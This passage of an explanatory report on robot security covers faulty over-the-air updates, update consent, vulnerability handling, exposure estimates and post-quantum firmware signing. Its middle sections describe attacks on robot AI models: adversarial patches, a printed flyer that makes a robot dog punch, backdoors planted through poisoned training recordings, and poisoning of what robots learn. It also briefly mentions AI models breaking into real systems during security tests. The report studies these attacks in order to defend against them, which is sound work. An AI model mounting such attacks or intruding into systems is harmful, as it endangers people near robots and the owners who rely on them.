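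By 14 October, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. The manufacturer opened an investigation that day and decided on a recall two days later. It knew of no crashes or injuries. It changed a policy on its servers to prevent the loss of power while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. The Drive's *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA Bricked Wrangler 4xes* adds that returning to the earlier software also solved the problem, and was safe because the update hadn't fixed anything critical.

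Better signatures wouldn't have helped, since the update came from the manufacturer. A brief health check after the restart might not have helped either, because the fault could appear later, during a drive. A canary group could have limited the number of cars affected, but only if somebody was watching the right signals. A group of one per cent of the recalled vehicles would have been about 242 cars, and at the rate owners complained to NHTSA, it would have produced about two complaints in four days. A maker shouldn't rely on complaints when the machine can report an unexpected processor reset automatically. The update also needed testing with the hybrid drive, even though it was for a different component.

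### Automatic updates or the owner's consent

Moran argues that automatic updates are essential for fixing flaws across large numbers of connected devices, many of which have no screen to ask for the owner's approval. Owners ignore notices, go on holiday and can't judge whether a fix is urgent. Their delay can also harm other people, because a hijacked robot such as the G1 could attack a neighbour's robot.

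The first argument for asking owners to consent is that they have to live with the result. An update can remove a feature, collect more data or, as with the Jeeps, stop a machine that was working. The owner may also know that someone will depend on the robot tonight, which the maker can't know. Asking also adds an obstacle for anyone who takes over the update channel, although few owners could recognise a malicious update.

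Uptane describes how a fleet operator, such as a rental company, can have more control over updates by running its own Director and choosing among the software the maker has signed. An attacker who took over that Director could combine incompatible versions. The operator can instead require both its own Director and the maker's to approve each update. This protects against a break-in at either one, but a disagreement between them blocks every update, including urgent fixes.

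A household robot should probably install security fixes automatically, with the owner choosing the hour and able to postpone them for a few days. New features and changes to data collection should wait for the owner's consent. The Jeep update contained no urgent fix, so owners would have lost little by declining it. This works only if makers release security fixes separately, because an owner who has to accept an unwanted feature to get a fix may refuse both.

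## Changing the model after deployment

At the CYBERSEC 2026 conference in Taiwan, researchers from the security company VicOne showed a robot dog a picture of a smiling woman, and the dog traced a heart with its front legs. When they put a printed flyer in front of the picture, the dog threw a punch instead. The flyer looked ordinary, but some phrases in large bold type mentioned combat stances and detecting hostility. According to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026), the dog ran a vision-language-action model that VicOne had trained to make a heart for the picture of the woman and a fighting pose for a picture of a boxer.

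VicOne sells robot security and trained this model itself, so its demonstration doesn't show how many commercial robots would react the same way. But university researchers have found the same weakness. UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes CHAI, a set of attacks that use generative AI to find wording a robot is likely to obey, then adjust the text's colour, size and position. The tests included drones making emergency landings and searching for a target.

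Nobody had to break into the dog, and its software and weights were genuine, so secure boot and attestation would have detected nothing wrong. To fix the flaw, the maker has to change the model. The update system can deliver new weights as easily as new code, but checking whether they have removed the flaw is much harder.

### Attacks through the camera

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker has calculated to make a model act wrongly. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), an 18-centimetre square patch in a real robot arm's workspace cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) used a textured ball 3 centimetres across and lowered success rates by 31 to 40 percentage points on average.

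The attacker doesn't need the robot's own weights if the robot's maker fine-tuned a public model (trained it further on particular tasks). In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) calculated patches on one group of simulated tasks and tried them on three others. OpenVLA, a public model, normally succeeded 53% to 78% of the time. With any of the seven patches in view, it succeeded at most 10% of the time. Another model, π<sub>0</sub>, resisted two of the three patches tested on it fairly well, but the third cut its success rate on long tasks from 85% to 8%.

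Some of these failures don't require a clever attacker. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, shone a simulated spotlight on a robot's workspace. The most harmful settings they found reduced the robot's success rate from 81.2% to zero, and random settings reduced it to 15.4%. The model performed poorly under almost any lighting that wasn't in its training data.

### Why retraining isn't like fixing a bug

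NVIDIA repaired Jetson's start-up script by removing the instructions that ran text as commands, and a reviewer could read the new script to confirm they were gone. A model has no such instructions to remove, and retraining it changes many weights at once, each of which affects how the robot responds to many scenes.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, 2 and 1, and sets a robot's speed by multiplying each weight by a number from the camera and adding the results. The speed is right in two ordinary scenes but too high when a patch is in view. The smallest change to the weights that corrects the speed in the patched scene makes them 1.7 and 0.1.

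| Scene | Camera numbers | Correct speed | Speed before | Speed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the patch | 1 and 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ordinary scene A | 2 and 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary scene B | 3 and −1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The repair has made the speed in scene A wrong, and no pair of weights gives the correct speed in all three scenes. A real model has billions of weights, which makes a good solution much more likely to exist, and developers include old tasks in the retraining so that the model can still do them. But they can only confirm that the model has kept the abilities they test.

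Watanabe and colleagues hardened a model against the spotlight by randomly changing the colours in its training images. This seemed to work in simulation, where the success rate stayed near 79% under the spotlight that had reduced the original model's rate to zero. They then tested the models on a real arm that had to pick up either a red or a blue ball. The original model succeeded 78.8% of the time in normal light, and the hardened one at most 48.8%. A robot that ignored colour would choose the right ball about half the time, so the training had apparently taught the model to disregard colour. The simulated tasks hadn't revealed this because the robot could do them without seeing colour.

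The researchers solved this by varying brightness, contrast and saturation but not hue. The resulting model succeeded 95.0% of the time in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. They could make this correction because they had tested an ability that the attack didn't target.

A maker can show that a known adversarial patch no longer works, but there are too many possible images to test them all. Mathematical guarantees exist only for limited kinds of attack. CertVLA provides one by repeatedly masking parts of the image and checking that the resulting actions agree. Wang and colleagues note that this is slow because the model must run several times for each decision. A proof about patches doesn't cover attacks outside its assumptions, such as misleading text or a lamp. Ma and colleagues warn that physical manipulations can keep working across different models and even after software updates.

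### Retraining, checking images and limiting motion

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, measured how well retraining works when the attacker adapts to it. They retrained the image-processing part of a model on images with adversarial patches, then calculated new patches for the retrained model. The success rates below are for long simulated tasks with patches in both cameras' views.

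| Condition | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| Patches made for the original model | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| Patches made for the model being tested | 10.0% | 43.8% |

A maker who tested only the old patches would greatly overestimate the repair. Retraining also gave almost no protection against a different attack. The older OpenVLA model's task success rate under that attack was still only 1% to 3% after retraining, although another retraining method raised it to between 43% and 73%. On a real arm with printed patches, retraining raised the success rate from 20.3% to 48.5%, compared with 68.0% for the original model without a patch.

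A maker with many specialised models may not need to retrain each one. Zhang and colleagues recorded how retraining had changed the weights of models for two groups of tasks, combined the changes, and added them to a model for a third group. That model's success on long tasks under the old patches rose to 79.4%. But adding both sets of changes at full strength lowered its success without any patch from 93.2% to 76.8%.

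Another defence checks the camera image before the robot acts on it. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, neither compressing nor blurring the images was enough to suppress the attack. Wang and colleagues instead use the sensors in the robot's joints to calculate where its arm should appear in the image, then compare this with where the model's internal features place the arm. A large difference suggests an attack, so the system masks the parts of the image that contribute most to the difference.

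A real robot arm completed its task in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence. The defence detected all 20 attacks. Patches that Wang and colleagues designed to avoid detection were much less effective. But the defence can't detect an attack that leaves the robot's view of its own arm undisturbed, which might include VicOne's flyer. False alarms also matter in a system that checks every frame. At five frames a second, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would interrupt the robot about every 200 seconds.

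Independent motion limits act on the model's output, so they can block a dangerous movement whatever caused it. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a shield that surrounds a robot arm's gripper, wrist and forearm with five imaginary ellipsoids and puts another around an object the robot must not touch. Before each movement, the shield looks for the motion closest to the model's command that keeps the arm's ellipsoids apart from the object's. In simulation, it reduced the share of trials with a collision from 66% to 27%. A real arm touched the object in 3 of 16 trials with the shield and 11 of 16 without it.

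Agarwal tested the shield with moving objects rather than attacks. The shield uses cameras and another AI model to find the object, so an attacker might fool it as well. When the shield can't find a safe motion, it carries out the model's original command. A product would need a safer fallback, such as slowing down or holding still, depending on what the robot was carrying. Limits that don't rely on cameras, such as a maximum force or speed, are harder to fool, but they are the same whether the robot is touching a person or a cushion.

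Feng and colleagues recommend combining model training with checks during operation and hardware safeguards, and the results above support this. Retraining helps the robot finish its task under attacks similar to those it was trained on, while motion limits reduce the harm when the model fails. But the defences can interfere with each other. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that a safety filter's corrections can push a robot into situations missing from its model's training data, so the maker has to test the model with the filter switched on.

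### Testing and releasing new weights

For each new model, the maker should record where every training demonstration came from and who could have changed it, because a handful of poisoned recordings among hundreds can plant a backdoor. VicOne's *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical* warns that backdoors planted in training survive both evaluation and fine-tuning. That is a security vendor's claim, but it is a good reason to return to weights from before the poisoning instead of trying to train the backdoor out.

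Engineers next test for lost abilities by running the old and new models on the same tasks, including tasks unrelated to the repair. A small number of trials can easily miss a loss. If the old model succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 85%, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 4.7 percentage points with 100 trials of each model, and by about 2.1 points with 500.

To test security, engineers repeat the known attacks, create new ones against the new weights, and try types of attack that they left out of training. If the model passes, the maker signs it and sends it to a canary group before releasing it to the whole fleet. The maker then has to keep looking for the original fault, because it may still occur in conditions the tests didn't include.

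The American robotaxi company Waymo had this problem with a software fix for cars that had been illegally passing stopped school buses. Published accounts don't establish whether a learned model was to blame. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company said it believed recent fixes were sufficient. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating further school bus incidents in Austin, including two in January 2026.

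On 6 November 2026, the road safety regulator NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked in 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and NHTSA has not reached a conclusion.

A maker that doesn't yet have a working fix can restrict what the machine does. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 after some had entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the cars are staying off freeways until a final fix exists. The maker of a household robot could similarly stop it from handling knives or using stairs until a new model passes its tests.

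### How long the canary group has to run

Suppose a new model fails at random, at an average rate of λ failures an hour. The chance of seeing no failures in n hours is e<sup>−λn</sup>, which drops to 5% when λn is about 3. So if the canary group runs for n hours without a failure, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

To show a failure rate below one per 1,000 hours, the group has to run for about 3,000 hours in total. Fifty robots working 12 hours a day provide 600 hours a day, so this takes five days. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,740 hours, or nearly eight days. Rarer failures take much longer to rule out.

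| Failure rate to rule out | Hours without a failure | With 50 robots | With 2,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 5 days | 1.5 hours |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 500 days | 12.5 days |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 13.7 years | 125 days |

The first row is a weak standard for a large fleet. If 20,000 robots work 12 hours a day, one failure per 1,000 hours means 240 failures every day. That may be tolerable if the robots drop socks, but not if they burn people. For dangerous failures, the maker has to rely mainly on motion limits, simulation and tests that create difficult situations.

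The maker also can't easily tell whether the new model is worse than the old one. If the old model fails once per 1,000 hours, the maker expects about three failures in 3,000 hours. A new model that fails twice as often would average six, but has a 15% chance of producing three or fewer.

The canary group still has to resemble the fleet, since a thousand hours in one tidy flat are less informative than an hour in each of a thousand homes. The maker also has to detect every failure and restart the count whenever it changes the weights. The calculations apply only to accidents, so five days without a failure are almost no evidence of how the robot would respond to a patch that an attacker designed for it.

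### Approving a machine that keeps changing

A safety certificate normally covers only the version that inspectors examined. If the maker releases new model weights every month, the robots in use will soon differ from the certified version. Repeating the whole inspection for each release would be slow and expensive, and might lead the maker to postpone fixes.

In *ICAN-DEPLOY*, Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) propose giving the robot an identity that stays the same through updates. They compute a SHA-256 hash from six items: the robot's basic instructions, the rules for its environment, the rules for its operation, the names of its capabilities, its assigned persona and the version of the software that runs it. The hash omits the version of each capability, so replacing version 1.0.0 of "grasp" with 1.1.0 doesn't change it, but adding a new capability called "cut" does.

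In tests on a simulated robot arm, the hash never changed during 100 canary cycles, whereas a comparison system that included the version numbers produced three different hashes in each cycle. In another 50 runs, the monitoring software was deliberately crashed partway through the canary period, and the system returned to the old version every time.

Records are easier to follow when they refer to one lasting identity, and a changed hash would alert an inspector to a change in the robot's rules or list of capabilities. But the hash stayed the same because the designers had left out the part that changes. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a later version of "grasp" could use much more force under the same identity. Their tests didn't show that new versions were safe either. The 100 cycles lasted 51 minutes in total, so even with no failures, the tests would only have shown a failure rate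 below about 3.6 an hour.

The identity hash therefore can't justify extending a safety certificate to new weights. It could supplement test results for each release and a separate hash of the weights, which attestation can check.

Under a 2022 law, medical device makers can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

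For example, a plan for a heart monitor might let the maker retrain the model on new patients' data if the retrained model still detects at least 95% of dangerous rhythms in a fixed test and raises no more false alarms than before. A version that detects 94% wouldn't qualify, regardless of how its capabilities are named. Unlike ICAN-Deploy's hash, such a plan ties approval to measured behaviour.

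This approach has weaknesses too. A maker that tries many versions against the same test may eventually pass by luck, and a plan can't describe the repair for an attack that nobody has discovered. It is still the better approach for robots, as long as the tests cover lost abilities and new attacks. A fixed identity could help an inspector confirm that a robot hasn't gained capabilities outside the plan.

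### Robots that keep learning

Some robots keep learning in the owner's home by changing their weights, storing memories or adding new skills. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), an essay from the group behind ICAN-Deploy, points out that a hash of the weights is out of date as soon as the robot learns something. The maker then can't use attestation to distinguish normal learning from tampering unless the robot also keeps a signed record of each change.

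An attacker can exploit a robot's ability to learn after deployment by poisoning its experience. A visitor might repeatedly correct the robot in a harmful way, or put misleading signs where it practises. In the essay's example, a robot learns to grip a flexible glass shelf lower down, which is harmless. If it generalised this into a rule to ignore its grip limits whenever it was uncertain, it would remove a safeguard.

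The researchers would let the robot learn freely within a fixed set of permissions. A program outside the model would check the effect of each action, and any wider permission would need the operator's signature. They acknowledge that this works only if the program judges effects correctly, which is still an unsolved problem for open-ended actions. The approach also limits only what the robot may do, so the robot could still learn to do a permitted job badly.

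If robots share what they learn, one poisoned robot could affect the whole fleet. A maker that collects robots' experience from homes should treat it as untrusted training data and run all the release tests on the resulting model.

Learning can also cause drift, a gradual change in behaviour without any attacker. Suppose each night's learning lowers a robot's success rate by 0.2 percentage points. Comparing each night's results with the previous night's would miss such a small loss, but after 50 nights the total is 10 points. The robot should repeat a fixed set of tests and compare the results with those from its original release.

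The robot needs a restore point, a saved state it can return to if it drifts too far or learns something harmful. The restore point must include more than the model's weights.

| What to save | Why the robot needs it |
|---|---|
| Original weights and everything learned since | To undo the learning without losing the maker's model |
| Memories and learned skills | To stop the robot from relearning the same fault from a stored memory |
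| Camera calibration and the settings that scale the model's outputs | To make the same weights produce the same movements |
| Versions of the software and safety rules | To know which combination passed the tests |
| Dated record of the experience used for learning | To find the last state before the poisoning |
| Hash and signature of the whole set | To detect tampering with the restore point itself |

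The robot should keep restore points of different ages. If it saves one a week and keeps four, it can't undo poisoning that began two months ago, except by returning to the original model. When it goes back to a restore point, it should restore only what it has learned, and keep the current security fixes and safety rules. Old learning may not work properly with newer software, so the robot has to repeat its tests before it moves again. Restore points can also contain recordings from the household and information about its habits, which the robot has to be able to find and delete when the owner asks.

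## Finding and fixing flaws in devices already in use

A robot with a security flaw is open to attack until somebody finds the flaw, the maker produces new software or weights to fix it, and the robot installs them. Engineers call this process vulnerability handling, and it often involves several companies.

### From a report to a repaired robot

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malformed video message can give a stranger control of the household robot. She reports the flaw to the maker with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. Some makers pay for such reports. Laflamme earned $6,700 for his work on the Unitree G1, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. A researcher who gets no answer can turn to a coordinator such as INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. INCIBE can also assign a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.

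The maker's engineers reproduce the attack and work out which models and versions it affects. In this example, they trace the fault to a video library, a package of ready-made code from a supplier. The supplier has to correct the library, and then the maker has to build the corrected version into its own software, test the update on every robot model, sign it and release it to a canary group. The robots stay exposed while both companies work. NVIDIA's fix for the Jetson start-up script, for instance, could protect a robot only after the robot's maker included it in an update.

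After releasing a fix, the maker should repeat the original attack on an updated robot, because the fix can fail or can work on one model but not another. The maker can then use the fleet's version reports to find robots that still lack the fix.

### Inventories of software and models

To find out quickly which products contain a faulty library, the maker needs a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of each product's software components with their suppliers and versions. Without one, engineers may have to reconstruct what went into a release from years ago. Underhill (2026) explains in *Why Embedded Device Security Requires a Lifecycle Approach* that this is hard because development environments disappear, teams change, and uneven updates leave a fleet running many different versions.

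An SBOM can also be wrong, because a supplier's list may not match what the build tools put into the finished firmware. Underhill therefore recommends producing the list from the firmware itself. His main source is the chief executive of Finite State, which sells this kind of analysis, but the advice makes sense for a maker that can't inspect its suppliers' source code. Even a correct list shows only that a component is present. If the robot never uses the faulty part of a library, the maker can report this in a standard format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), so that customers don't spend time on a flaw that doesn't affect the robot.

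An ordinary SBOM may list the AI model as a single file, or leave it out. The security company VicOne includes AI inventories, or AI BOMs, among the robot components it analyses. A useful AI BOM would record at least the following.

| What the inventory records | How the maker uses it after a report |
|---|---|
| Public model that the maker started from | Finds every product built on a model that turns out to contain a backdoor |
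| Training datasets and their suppliers | Finds every model trained on poisoned recordings |
| Hash of each released set of weights | Finds which robots run the affected model |
| Software that prepares images and runs the model | Checks whether the fault is in this code rather than the weights |

Engineers can check a software inventory against the firmware because compiled libraries leave recognisable code. They can rarely tell from a model's weights which datasets it was trained on, so if nobody recorded the datasets during training, engineers may be unable to identify them later. A dataset inventory only identifies models that might have a problem, so the maker still has to test each one.

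### A public database of robot flaws

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of published flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November.

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
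| Attacker has to touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robot flaw with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaw that could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

For AI software, the share with a confirmed fix was 90%.

These figures cover the flaws researchers have published, which may differ from the flaws robots have. The eight hardware records don't show that hardware flaws are rare, because a hardware attack requires buying a robot and taking it apart, while anyone can study an app or a network service from a desk. Only 255 records are specific to robots, so drones and AI software may account for much of the 79.1%. The safety figure is based on the group's own judgement rather than on demonstrated attacks.

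The gap in fixes may partly reflect missing evidence. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a repair, while a robot maker may correct a flaw without announcing it. But even if makers had quietly fixed half of the 128 robot flaws without a confirmed fix, a quarter of all the robot flaws would remain unfixed, compared with at most a tenth for AI software. The group also isn't fully independent, because researchers from VicOne's laboratory organise its hacking events, according to CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity*.

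### How long a fleet stays exposed

A maker can estimate a fleet's exposure in device-days, where one device-day is one vulnerable robot in use for one day. Suppose 10,000 robots have a flaw, the maker takes 90 days to produce a fix, and half of the remaining robots install it every 30 days. The exposure is

E = ND + Nh/ln 2

where N is the number of robots, D the days until the fix exists, and h the days in which the number without it halves. The first term is 10,000 × 90, or 900,000 device-days. The second adds up the shrinking number of robots that still lack the fix and comes to about 433,000. The total is about 1.33 million, two thirds of it before the fix exists.

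| Case | Before the fix | After the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 900,000 | 433,000 | 1.33 million |
| Fix takes 45 days | 450,000 | 433,000 | 0.88 million |
| Number without the fix halves every 15 days | 900,000 | 216,000 | 1.12 million |
| Maker needs 60 more days after the supplier's fix | 1,500,000 | 433,000 | 1.93 million |
| 500 robots never install it and run for ten more years | 900,000 | 2,236,000 | 3.14 million |

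Halving the time it takes to produce a fix helps more than halving the time it takes to install it. But a few robots that never update can matter more than everything else, because they stay vulnerable indefinitely after the maker releases the fix.

The 30-day figure is also optimistic for company computers. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports data from the security company Detectify showing that 86% to 97% of the serious flaws still open at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old. If new flaws appeared at a steady rate and firms fixed half of the remainder every 30 days, only 12.5% would be that old. At the same steady rate, a share of 86% would mean that fixing half takes nearly 14 months. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reports a similar problem from Verizon's data, even though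 CISA's list contains only flaws that attackers are known to have used. A robot that updates itself overnight should get fixes sooner than a server that needs scheduled maintenance, but the fleet's version reports are needed to confirm this.

Counting device-days also treats every day as equally dangerous. Before a flaw is published, perhaps only the researcher and the maker know about it. If the flaw is published when the fix is released, and publication makes an attack ten times as likely on any given day, the period after the fix accounts for 83% of the danger in the original example, so installing the fix quickly matters most.

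### AI-assisted discovery and attack

AI is making flaws much easier to find. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Anthropic's models found more than a hundred bugs in the part of the kernel that checks small programs before running them.

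Many robots run Linux, so their makers have to decide which Linux fixes matter for their machines. At ten minutes each, a thousand fixes would take an engineer 167 hours to review, or about a month of full-time work. AI can help with the sorting, and with an accurate inventory of a robot's software, engineers can skip fixes to code it doesn't contain. Testing the fixes on real robots is harder to speed up.

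In September 2026, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A maker that lets an AI agent repair its fleet unsupervised might disable thousands of robots, while an attacker loses little when an attempt fails. At the time, software companies were releasing patches at record rates, but observers hadn't seen a comparable rise in attacks.

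Two months later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) described in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers combined automated tools, originally built for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that attackers had used one automated tool, ARTEX, against sectors including manufacturing and healthcare since at least August.

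Hacked robots don't appear in the published accounts of these warnings. But the NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems that lack security fixes, as many robots do. Over the summer, AI models from several companies got into real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. A robot with a default password, like the Go2, would be an easy target for such a model.

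### Protecting a robot that has no fix

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, the four-legged robot used by armed forces, has at least six published flaws. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) covers three in version 0.27.2, and INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) covers three more in version 5.5.0 of the controller app. Both advisories state that no solution had been reported. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I. repeated this for the newer flaws, although Ghost Robotics may have made fixes that the advisories don't mention. INCIBE lists no workarounds, but some can be inferred from the causes of the flaws.

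| Cause | Effect | Severity | What an operator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: control messages lack encryption and identity checks | Stranger takes full control | 9.2 | Turn off the mobile connection; restrict Wi-Fi |
| 2025: network ports accept any device | Stranger reaches the robot's internal data | 8.7 | Lock or cover the ports |
| 2025: app contains login details | Stranger takes full control | 7.0 | Change the passwords, if the robot allows it |
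| 2026: control page needs no login | Stranger sees the cameras and steers | 8.7 | Restrict access to the robot's Wi-Fi |
| 2026: app accepts extra sessions | Stranger watches unnoticed | 7.7 | Watch for unknown devices on the network |
| 2026: messages can be altered on the way | Operator loses control and can't regain it | 8.7 | Keep a separate means of stopping the robot |

The severity scores understate the danger because they leave out the risk to people near the robot. They measure lost secrecy, altered data and lost service on the robot itself, and INCIBE's ratings record no effect on anything outside it. The security company IOActive (2026) considers the risk to people nearby the main reason to study robots.

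The cheapest protection is usually network isolation, which means putting the robot on a network that only the devices it works with can reach. Chen, Der and colleagues scanned the public internet's entire IPv4 address range for robots running ROS and found systems that anyone online could contact. Most of them probably didn't need to be publicly reachable. For homes, Modern Robotics & A.I. recommends giving smart devices their own Wi-Fi network, which keeps a hijacked robot away from the family's computers. But isolation from the internet wouldn't stop the 2026 attacks on the Vision 60, which begin on the robot's own Wi-Fi. If the older flaws haven't been fixed either, an attacker could get onto that network with the login details in the app or by plugging a device into a port.

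Disabling a function removes whatever flaws it contains, but the user loses the function. A household robot can do without remote viewing for a month, but a Vision 60 that patrols beyond Wi-Fi range may need its mobile connection. Its operator would then have to add an encrypted link that the robot's own software doesn't provide, or keep the robot within Wi-Fi range.

Monitoring works best from outside the robot, since an attacker with full control can alter its logs. A separate router can detect a second controller or a connection with an unfamiliar address. The response has to be automatic to prevent an injury, because a robot moving at one metre a second can cross a five-metre room before anyone reads the alert.

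Hard limits on force and speed protect people even when an attacker controls the software that sends the robot its commands. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a 50-kilogram robot has 100 joules at 2 metres a second but only about 6 at half a metre a second. The limits work only if the attacker can't disable them, and on some robots an attacker could. Fortune (2017) reported that IOActive remotely disabled key safety features on a Universal Robots arm built to work beside people without a cage. Alias Robotics' *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) describes a safety controller whose default password let an intruder switch off the safety features.

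A maker should therefore set the maximum force and speed in the motor electronics, or in a safety controller that accepts changes only while someone holds down a physical switch. The stop button also needs its own circuit, since the Vision 60's operator could lose the normal control link. On a legged robot, the button should lower the machine before cutting the power, so it doesn't fall on someone.

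### Deadlines for publishing a flaw

Many researchers give a maker a deadline, often 90 days, and then publish the flaw whether or not a fix exists. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* argues that robot makers should face deadlines because most ignore security flaws completely, and because pressure to fix flaws sooner leaves attackers less time. The company's policy, adapted from Google's, makes some allowance for slightly late fixes. Alias has a commercial interest because it sells robot security, but Shark's slow repair, which came shortly after the researcher went public, supports its argument. Publication also lets owners know about the danger so they can isolate the robot.

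The objection is that 90 days may be too short to fix a machine that moves. A supplier and a maker may each need weeks, and a rushed update could stop a car on the road, as a faulty Jeep update did. Publishing a flaw also helps attackers immediately, while owners have to wait for protection. If the maker releases its fix on the day of publication and installation proceeds at the rate in the example above, 5,000 of the 10,000 robots are still vulnerable a month later. With AI tools, an attacker may need much less than a month to turn a technical description into a working attack.

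Staying silent about a flaw is becoming less likely to keep it secret, which weakens that objection. Google's and Anthropic's AI independently found the same 18-year-old flaw in server firmware, and criminals could also use AI to find a robot's flaw. A fixed deadline is therefore the better rule, though a maker that is visibly close to a fix should get a short extension, as NVIDIA did from ONEKEY over the Jetson flaw.

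Owners need to know which versions are affected, what an attacker could do and how to protect the robot, but they don't need a working attack program. The researcher can withhold the program until most robots have the fix, though attackers may work out the attack by comparing the old and new software. If the maker has no fix, as INCIBE reported for the Vision 60, attackers can't make that comparison, and withholding the details gives operators more time to lock the ports and change the passwords.

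## Replacing cryptography in devices that outlive it

Every software fix a maker sends to its robots relies on a digital signature that nobody else can produce. Most devices now in use check RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the secret key. Elliptic-curve signatures rest on a different mathematical problem and need much shorter keys. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so cryptographers have developed post-quantum cryptography, a set of encryption and signature methods designed to resist such computers. A web browser can adopt these methods in an ordinary update, but a robot built to last 15 years may contain a chip that can't be updated to use them.

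### An algorithm fixed in the chip

No update can change the signature method in a boot ROM, even if spare fuses let the maker change the key. If the ROM supports only RSA, the maker can still install an operating system that checks ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature, and the robot will work normally. But whenever the robot starts, the ROM will still accept any bootloader with a valid RSA signature, so an attacker who can forge such a signature could take control before the operating system starts.

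In the mailing-list discussion *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Ounsworth (2025) suggested calling this problem "Trust-Now-Forge-Later", after "harvest now, decrypt later", in which an attacker records encrypted data and waits for a way to read it. A maker can't protect encrypted video that an attacker has already recorded. But a signature only has to resist forgery for as long as some device accepts it, so a robot is safe if it switches signature schemes in time. A robot that can't switch remains exposed for the rest of its life.

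For this reason, the US National Security Agency (NSA) put firmware first in its timetable for US national security systems. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) quotes the agency's advice to prefer the new algorithms for signing firmware by 2025 and use only those by 2030. A robot sold in 2026 that lasts 15 years will still be working 11 years after the 2030 deadline.

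### What a forged signature would allow

An attacker who can calculate a secret key from a public one doesn't have to break in anywhere, because every robot contains the maker's public key. Keeping the secret key offline doesn't help, and neither does requiring several signatures if all the keys use the same algorithm. If Uptane's Root role requires signatures from five of eight keys, the attacker would do the calculation five times. The maker would find no sign of a theft, and switching to new keys that use the same algorithm would only make the attacker repeat the work.

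The attacker would still have to deliver the forged update, either by taking over the download server or the robot's network connection, or by getting physical access to the robot. They would then control the whole robot and could replace the update program with one that rejects the maker's repairs. The forged software would pass secure boot. Attestation would record an unfamiliar hash, but if the chip signs its reports with the same weak algorithm, the attacker could forge the reports too.

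The maker therefore has to switch algorithms before anyone can forge the old signatures. Once forgery is possible, a robot that can check only the old signatures can't distinguish the maker's update from an attacker's.

### Published attacks on RSA

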